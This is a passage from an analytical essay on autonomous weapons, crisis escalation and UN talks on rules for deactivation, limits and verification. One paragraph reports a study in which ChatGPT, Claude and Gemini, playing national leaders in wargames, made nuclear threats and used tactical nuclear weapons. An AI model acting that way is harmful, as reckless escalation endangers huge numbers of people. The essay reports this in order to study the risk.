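The game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies may not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. It also led Wong's team to expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to calm things down. Perhaps the most worrying result is that each player who used the autonomy setting to give the machines more freedom, in order to look determined, also removed a check that could have slowed the fighting.

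RAND's game identified a way that a crisis could escalate inadvertently, but a single game cannot show how likely that is. The team did not play the same crisis with crewed forces only, so the results cannot show whether it would have escalated anyway. The outcome also depended on assumptions about machines that did not exist. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games. A 2026 War on the Rocks article on AI and wargaming argues that games are most useful for studying how and why players reach decisions, such as which intelligence they discount.

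A later series of games at Stanford's Hoover Institution examined a mistake by an automated defence system. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing a Chinese military leader in one of them in autumn 2025. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in May 2026, and the United States had sent an aircraft carrier to the region. The players had to decide whether to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of all Chinese ships nearby. The hub had been right in 95% of tests but had never been used in combat.

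In the game, Keating's group switched the system on but required human approval before it fired. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American service members. The United States then began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy and came close to a formal alliance. All the groups kept a person in the loop however dangerous the crisis became, which supports Horowitz's view that people are reluctant to give up control. The deaths show a limit of that view, because they happened despite the approval requirement.

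The organisers had written the malfunction into the script, so the game is not evidence of how often malfunctions would happen. It is better evidence of how people react, but the participants were sitting in a conference room. Real officers who thought a missile was seconds away might have chosen the automatic setting.

Researchers have also run wargames in which language models play the leaders. Keating reports that a King's College London study of February 2026 found ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini extremely likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargames, has seen similar results, but other researchers have prompted models to be less aggressive. Another article in War on the Rocks warns that every run of a given model has the same biases, so playing a game a thousand times does not reveal them. These results are a good reason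 to keep chatbots away from decisions about war, but they reveal little about autonomous weapons, whose software classifies sensor readings and follows firing rules rather than making a leader's decisions.

### The flash crash and the missing exchange

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9%, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. American regulators traced the start to an investor's program that at 2:32 p.m. began selling about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Futures are agreements to buy or sell at a later date. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

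At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange where these futures traded automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The regulators reported that selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. A single case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing is consistent with that explanation, and five seconds was long enough for traders and programs to reassess prices that had become absurdly low.

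The pause covered only futures in Chicago. Many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges, and some traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that stop trading in an individual share when its price moves too far too fast.

The crash is a useful model of the danger because it shows that programs can drive each other to a result none of their owners wanted, and that a short interruption can break the cycle. Scharre writes in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes that markets have. Altmann and Sauer explain that the exchange could impose a pause because it had authority over all the traders, while no such authority exists over countries at war.

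Several other things helped the market that would not help two navies. Traders could profit by buying during the panic, and their buying helped end it, whereas a captain who holds fire during a battle may lose the ship. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades, but deaths in battle can't be undone. The trading pause also lasted equally long for everyone. If only Blue stops for five seconds, Red's missiles keep coming, and one flying at 300 metres a second covers another 1.5 kilometres.

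The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a substitute that needs no common authority. Each military would build automatic limits into its own systems to restrict their actions once the fighting passes a set intensity. For example, Blue's software might keep shooting down incoming missiles but, after three engagements in a minute, stop firing at launchers and ships until an officer allows it to resume. This would reduce *a* in the formula above without leaving Blue defenceless.

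Such a rule is worth having, but Red could exploit it like any known limit. If Red learned that Blue's attacks stop after three engagements, it could send three decoys before its real force. Blue could make the rule harder to exploit by keeping the number secret or changing it often, but Red would then be less able to rely on Blue's restraint.

### Hotlines, incident agreements and distance

Governments have tried to improve communication between adversaries through agreements. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet leaders could take many hours to arrive. After the crisis, in 1963, the two countries set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow.

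A hotline cannot stop an exchange that lasts 70 seconds, but it can help afterwards, when leaders are deciding whether to order more attacks. Blue's leader could tell Red's leader about the glint and order Blue's weapons to break off, which would make the explanation much easier to believe. If the weapons have no recall link, Blue's leader can only promise that they will stop when their fuel runs out. The other side also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

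Incident agreements are meant to prevent the first mistake. In 1972, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, such as keeping clear of each other and not simulating attacks. These rules do not fully cover uncrewed systems. In 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it. CNAS (2024) points out that this would have broken the agreement if the drone had had a crew. Some maritime rules also require a lookout on duty, which an uncrewed vessel cannot provide.

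Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. They could also use it to discuss accidents before tensions rose. In a CNAS report, Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, found that successful measures of this kind have been rare. He saw the most promise in rules that build on existing safety agreements and that each side can check.

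Shugart based part of the report on a tabletop game that CNAS and Hoover ran about a crisis in the South China Sea, in which both sides had large uncrewed forces. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China did not. Shugart compares this to driving carefully among reckless drivers. The formula for automatic replies supports adopting rules unilaterally, because one side can sometimes end a spiral alone. But such rules are easy to follow in peacetime, and a navy may abandon them when it expects an attack.

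Distance is the closest substitute for a pause, because it gives people time on every approach without anyone having to order a pause. The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is 4 kilometres wide. A drone flying at 25 metres a second needs 160 seconds to cross it, which could be enough for an officer to look at the picture and decide. A missile flying at 300 metres a second needs about 13 seconds. To get two minutes' warning of that missile, the two sides would have to keep their forces 36 kilometres apart.

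An agreed boundary is also easier to check than a rule about software. Each side can see on radar whether the other's drones have crossed a line, but not whether they need approval to fire. A false satellite signal or a failed link could cause a drone to cross by accident, so the agreement would need a way to report strays, and the owner would need a way to recall or deactivate them before the other side opened fire.

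Countries are least likely to agree to keep their autonomous weapons apart in the places where they most need separation. Altmann and Sauer thought the leading military powers would reject a deal to keep swarms apart and to exclude targets such as nuclear weapons from autonomous attack, because they would lose too much military capability. That seems right for full separation in contested waters, where the purpose of a patrol is often to move close to the other side. A narrower agreement to keep armed autonomous systems away from nuclear submarines and early-warning radars is more likely, because each side would be protecting its own deterrent as well as its rival's.

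## Rules that states have drafted on limits and deactivation

Most diplomatic work on autonomous weapons concerns what people must decide and build in before activation, rather than how far apart rival forces should stay. Since 2024 the GGE has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised as states commented on it. For the final year, the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists two versions of the rolling text, a draft report in July, a revised draft on 3 September and the final report, which the group adopted the next day. Some of the changes in wording affect which weapons the text would allow.

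### The draft of December 2025

The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 lists five measures, A to E, through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. Measure A concerns the chain of command, and the other four concern the weapon and its mission.

Under measure B, the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The draft sets no figures for these four usual limits, so a state that let a weapon search 700 square kilometres for six hours would still have limited both area and time.

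Measure E would confine the weapon to a "defined perimeter" and to "military objects". The perimeter largely repeats measure B's limit on area. The restriction to military objects adds a further limit, but it does not exclude the hardest cases, such as a bridge or a house whose use changes.

Under Measure C, a weapon should not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The effect of this rule depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted. For example, a weapon might start with a search area of 25 square kilometres and widen it by 10% whenever it finds nothing. Each step looks minor, but after six of them the weapon is searching 44 square kilometres, an increase of 77%. To prevent this, a state would have to measure each change against the original limit, not the previous one.

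Under Measure D, states should ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

The draft uses "should" for the whole list of measures, so they are advice, but it adds that states "must" take them into account when they design, develop and use weapons. A state could therefore consider a stop link, decide against it and still comply with the draft.

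### What "and/or" allows

Measure D uses the words "and/or", so a weapon meets it if people can deactivate it, if it shuts itself off, or both. A drone with no receiver meets the measure if it has a self-destruct timer. The word "timely" applies only to deactivation by people, so the timer could run for six hours or six days. The drone in the clinic example would meet the measure with a timer set for noon, two hours after the strike.

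The wording would also allow a drone with a stop link and no timer. If an enemy jams the link, the drone can keep searching until its fuel runs out. The draft sets no reliability standard for either device, unlike the rules on scatterable mines, which cap the share that may fail.

Replacing "and/or" with "and" would close both gaps but would also rule out some weapons that few people worry about. A rule that depended on how long the weapon searches would fit the danger better. The table compares the draft with two alternatives, and its ten-minute threshold is only an illustration.

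| Weapon | Draft: link and/or shut-off | Link and shut-off | Shut-off always, link if the search exceeds ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submunition that attacks within seconds or destroys itself | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Drone that searches for two hours, with a timer but no link | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Drone that searches for two hours, with a link but no timer | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
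| Drone that searches for two hours, with both | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The time-based rule also has a drawback. Radio hardly penetrates deep water, so the rule would ban a mine like CAPTOR even though it lies where civilians do not go. Drafters would have to accept the ban or write an exception for such places.

### What the group adopted in September 2026

The group did not keep all of the December wording in the report it adopted. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the adopted report with the rolling text of June 2026 and finds that the group removed many of the safeguards. The account below relies on that comparison and on automatic transcripts of the meetings, not on the text of the adopted report, so what happened to some clauses is uncertain.

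| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target, duration, area | States should limit them | Not among the deletions that Hankyoreh 21 lists |
| Number of engagements | States should limit it | Removed |
| Weapon changing its own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Removed according to Hankyoreh 21, but Türkiye cited a clause on parameters hours before adoption |
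| Deactivation or automatic shut-off | Either is enough | Not among the listed deletions; exact wording uncertain |
| Defined perimeter, military objects only | Separate measure | Probably dropped as a separate measure before the final week |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Removed |
| Making or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States shall refrain | Removed |

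Several of these changes came very late. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, Chile regretted that the revised draft no longer covered manufacture or required weapons to be explainable, but noted that it still required them to be predictable, reliable and traceable. Hankyoreh 21 found none of those words in the adopted report. Norway had warned the same afternoon that the chair had found a "razor-thin landing zone" and that a weaker text would be hard to accept. According to another United Nations transcript, Austria later told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

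Hankyoreh 21 reports that Israel wanted to cut the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects because, in its view, the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available and does not separately require forces to foresee the weapon's effects. The United States wanted the ban cut because it thought the ban repeated another paragraph, which allows forces to use these weapons only in accordance with the law. Austria replied that the ban had been in the draft for a long time without objection and only restated existing duties.

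Israel is right that the law does not demand perfect foresight. But proportionality requires an officer to forecast a weapon's effects, which is impossible if the officer cannot anticipate them at all. The ban therefore added little to existing law, which supports the American point that it was repetitive. If it only restated existing law, deleting it removed no duty, though it did remove the most direct statement that some weapons are too unpredictable to activate.

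The limit on the number of engagements is a clearer loss. The chair had already removed it from a proposal during the final week. In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the words restored. Norway accepted that "scale of operation", a phrase still in the text, covered the number of attacks, but argued that a weapon that must stop for new authorisation after a set number of attacks stays closer to what its commander intended. The broad phrase may not be enough, because in the earlier example of a refugee column, the cap on attacks limited the harm once the column had arrived.

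The sources conflict on whether the adopted text kept the clause on mission parameters. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that it understood "paragraph 36D" to allow a weapon to act on its own within parameters that a person has authorised in advance. The group may have deleted the clause that evening, or it may have kept a weaker version that Hankyoreh 21 did not count as the same safeguard. Israel had proposed one such version, which would have forbidden only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL", because software may lawfully adjust itself within limits that engineers have set. Under that version, the widening search area in the earlier example would be acceptable as long as each resulting attack was lawful, and people could find out only afterwards that an attack was unlawful.

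The deactivation measure matters most for recall. China wanted to reword it so that designers would include suitable deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", arguing that some small weapons already deactivate when they lose contact. Applying the measure at the design stage has one advantage, since a receiver is much cheaper to include in a new design than to add to a finished weapon. But "as needed" leaves the decision to the state that builds the weapon. Neither China's wording nor the December draft would ensure that every weapon on a long search could be recalled.

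### Whether people must be able to act after activation

These details reflected a disagreement about when people must be able to exercise their judgement. Ireland proposed that they should keep the capacity to put it into effect "throughout the operation of the system". A drone with no receiver could hardly meet that requirement, because its commander cannot act on a new judgement after activating it.

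Singapore objected that air defence leaves only seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people cannot abort the attack, but that the software on board an autonomous weapon can still abort it by itself. Both points are sound, but the software cannot act on a report that reaches headquarters.

Norway answered that Ireland's proposal did not require constant control. Norway argued that if the law requires a judgement at some point in the attack, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. This test is more precise than the phrase "throughout the operation". A missile battery with twelve seconds to fire might meet it with a good target profile, since a new legal judgement is unlikely to be needed in that time. A weapon that searches for six hours would usually need a communications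 link to its operators.

Pakistan raised a related problem with the chair's wording, under which people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use will comply with the law. An officer could honestly make that determination at 06:00 and meet the requirement, whatever the weapon did afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act that even a careful officer lacks without a link to the weapon.

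The two sides agree more than their speeches suggest. Türkiye and Israel both argued that nothing in the text should require constant direct human control at every phase. The ICRC also told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself, as long as people control its effects. The main dispute is over whether people must be able to act on what they learn after activation.

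States also disagreed about word order. The draft said "human judgment and control", and the adopted report says "control and human judgment". Israel had argued that the old phrase suggested continuous control of the weapon. Pakistan feared that, with "human" no longer attached to "control", states could claim that a machine controls itself. Britain supported the new order because controls can include technical restrictions as well as human decisions. Some states accepted the change because the text also makes clear that humans exercise the control.

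States also disagreed about whether the list of measures creates duties. Israel called the measures practical tools and wanted "where appropriate" placed before them. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary by case, and Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Norway praised the chair's solution because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped the group agree, but it leaves unclear whether weapons designers have to install a receiver.

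### The ICRC's proposals and the Pentagon's directive

The ICRC wants a treaty with a different structure. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all others it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, use only where civilians are absent, and human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. Each weapon would have to meet all of these requirements, so a state could not use a self-destruct timer in place of a supervisor, or a supervisor in place of a small search area.

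In its later exception for weapons that people cannot deactivate, the ICRC treats automatic shut-off as a fallback and also asks for a backup device, whereas the GGE draft's "and/or" offered automatic shut-off as an equal choice. The ICRC also wanted the GGE to restore an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as warships. This would protect civilians better than the phrase "military objects" in measure E, but it would exclude bridges, trucks and most other things that armies attack on land as targets.

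Directive 3000.09 requires American forces' weapons to finish within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get an operator's input. The current text dates from 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Sari (2026) still cites it, which suggests but does not prove that the Pentagon has not revised it since. Sari also notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a second computer cannot supply the input.

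The directive shares a weakness with the GGE draft, because a weapon without a link complies if it can end the engagement by itself. But the directive ties that ending to an intended time and place, which measure D does not. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve the development and later the fielding of many autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that approval when the military need is urgent.

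A directive is also easier to change than a treaty. The Pentagon can quickly tighten it after an accident or relax it during a war, without asking any other government. An adversary can therefore learn something about American practice from the directive, but has no promise that the practice will continue.

### Treaty, political commitment or existing law

The main argument for a treaty is that states need a common approach. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a negotiating goal would settle nothing. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the adopted report did not reflect all the group's progress, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

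Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods. This argument has some force, since a navy that defends ships against missiles needs different controls from an army that hunts trucks. But a rule can allow for such differences without leaving every decision to the state using the weapon, as the GGE draft did by letting states choose their own figures for area and time. If each state also decides whether to have limits at all, its opponents cannot rely on those limits.

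Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text creates no new duties and should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye prefers a framework that records where states agree.

The United States has long favoured non-binding rules. It proposed a code of conduct in 2021, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI, under which states should adopt safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. States can agree on such documents faster than on a treaty and revise them as technology changes, and some governments that would never ratify a treaty may still follow them. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, summarises a 2025 statement in which the United States objected to the term "human control", arguing that it is new to the law and that states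 understand it differently. The United States wanted the GGE to detail existing legal requirements and specific measures for implementing them.

This is a good argument against relying on a slogan, but it also supports exact rules on links, timers and search areas, which the final text moved away from. Two states could agree that a weapon that searches for an hour needs a receiver without agreeing on what "human control" means.

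### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly before the conference. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By 4 September 2026 the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states wanted a binding instrument. The campaign counted support for a treaty in general rather than for a particular text, so its figure is not directly comparable with the earlier two.

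Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties to the CCW could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The CCW works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough to adopt the mandate.

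On 20 November, the parties agreed that the expert group would continue drafting a document of rules for two more years, until 2028, and recommend whether the document should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The parties did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, the form that binding rules take under the CCW.

The result is closer to what Russia and the United States wanted than to what Austria wanted, but it is useful to both sides because the experts can return to the number of engagements or the deactivation measure without first settling the legal form. Leaving the form open could also make them more cautious, because a government that might later be bound by a sentence has a reason to weaken it now. Any state can still block the recommendation in 2028.

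Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as campaigners and governments did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions a decade later. Those efforts produced strong treaties, but several major military powers never joined them. Russia has said that moving the discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive. A treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons would not bind them, though it might still influence them, for instance if allies refused to host weapons that nobody can recall. A CCW protocol might not bind them either, since each state decides which protocols to join.

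The wording of a rule may matter more here than whether it is legally binding. A binding protocol with the "and/or" wording of December 2025 would allow a weapon to search for six hours without a communications link. If the main producers followed a voluntary standard requiring receivers on long-range drones, it would prevent more deaths than such a protocol.

### What outsiders could check

Other states would also need a way to check whether a government was following the rules. Arms control has mostly relied on counting objects. Under the New START treaty, for example, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a nuclear missile. But many limits on an autonomous weapon exist only as settings in its software, and two drones that look identical can have different settings.

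| Feature | What an inspector could examine | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible search | Fuel tank or battery, observed flights | Whether a timer ends the search earlier |
| Number of attacks | Warhead or magazine | Whether software caps a full magazine |
| Stop link | Receiver and antenna, a recall on a test range | Whether the weapon obeys the order in wartime |
| Self-destruction | Firing device, tests on a sample | The timer setting on a particular mission |
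| Area and target profile | Little without access to the software | Almost everything |

Observers can use past flights to estimate how often a weapon exceeds a time limit, but only while its settings stay the same. If they track 100 flights and none lasts longer than two hours, the share that exceed two hours is probably below 3%, because at a 3% rate they would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the owner can load new settings the night before a war, and observers then can't learn anything about the next flight from those 100.

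Inspectors could detect a change of software without reading the code by running the program through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file almost certainly produces a different string, so if the string from a deployed drone matched the one from a drone they had tested, both would contain the same program. This could meet Türkiye's objection to sharing source code. A match would show only that the two copies are identical, not that the program is safe. Inspectors would also have to be sure they were reading the chip that flies the drone, not a decoy.

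The same tool could help after a disputed strike. Before each mission, a state could write the search area, time limit and target profile in a file, add a long random number, and deposit only the file's hash with a neutral body. If another state later complained, the owner could reveal the file, and the neutral body could check that it produced the deposited hash. Without the random number, an enemy who obtained the hash could learn where the drone was going by trying every plausible combination of settings. If there were 10,000 plausible search areas, 12 time limits and 10 target profiles, an ordinary computer could try all 1.2 million combinations within seconds.

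The scheme would prove that the owner had fixed some settings in advance, but not that the drone carried or followed them. An owner could also deposit ten different versions and reveal whichever one fitted the strike, so the neutral body would have to accept only one deposit per weapon. To connect the settings with what happened, investigators would need the weapon's records of its position, its sensor readings and any orders it received. The loss of the word "traceable" from the GGE text therefore matters, because delegates from the University of Nottingham had defined it for the group as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions.

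The December 2025 draft would not have created such a system. It encouraged states to share their practices for legal reviews of weapons voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. States would have investigated incidents through their own internal mechanisms. The draft did call for a new review when changes significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, which would have covered many software updates. According to Hankyoreh 21, the group deleted a similar clause from the June version.

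Drafters could rely more on physical limits, since these are the easiest to check. A rule might cap the battery of any weapon without a stop link at 30 minutes of flight. At 25 metres a second, such a drone could travel 45 kilometres, and an inspector could confirm the limit on a test bench. But a drone launched 40 kilometres from its search area would have just over three minutes left to search, so a battery cap suits short-range drones better. A long-range weapon such as the Hornet needs a battery or tank large enough to reach its target, which is also enough for hours of searching closer to the launch site, and only software would prevent that use.
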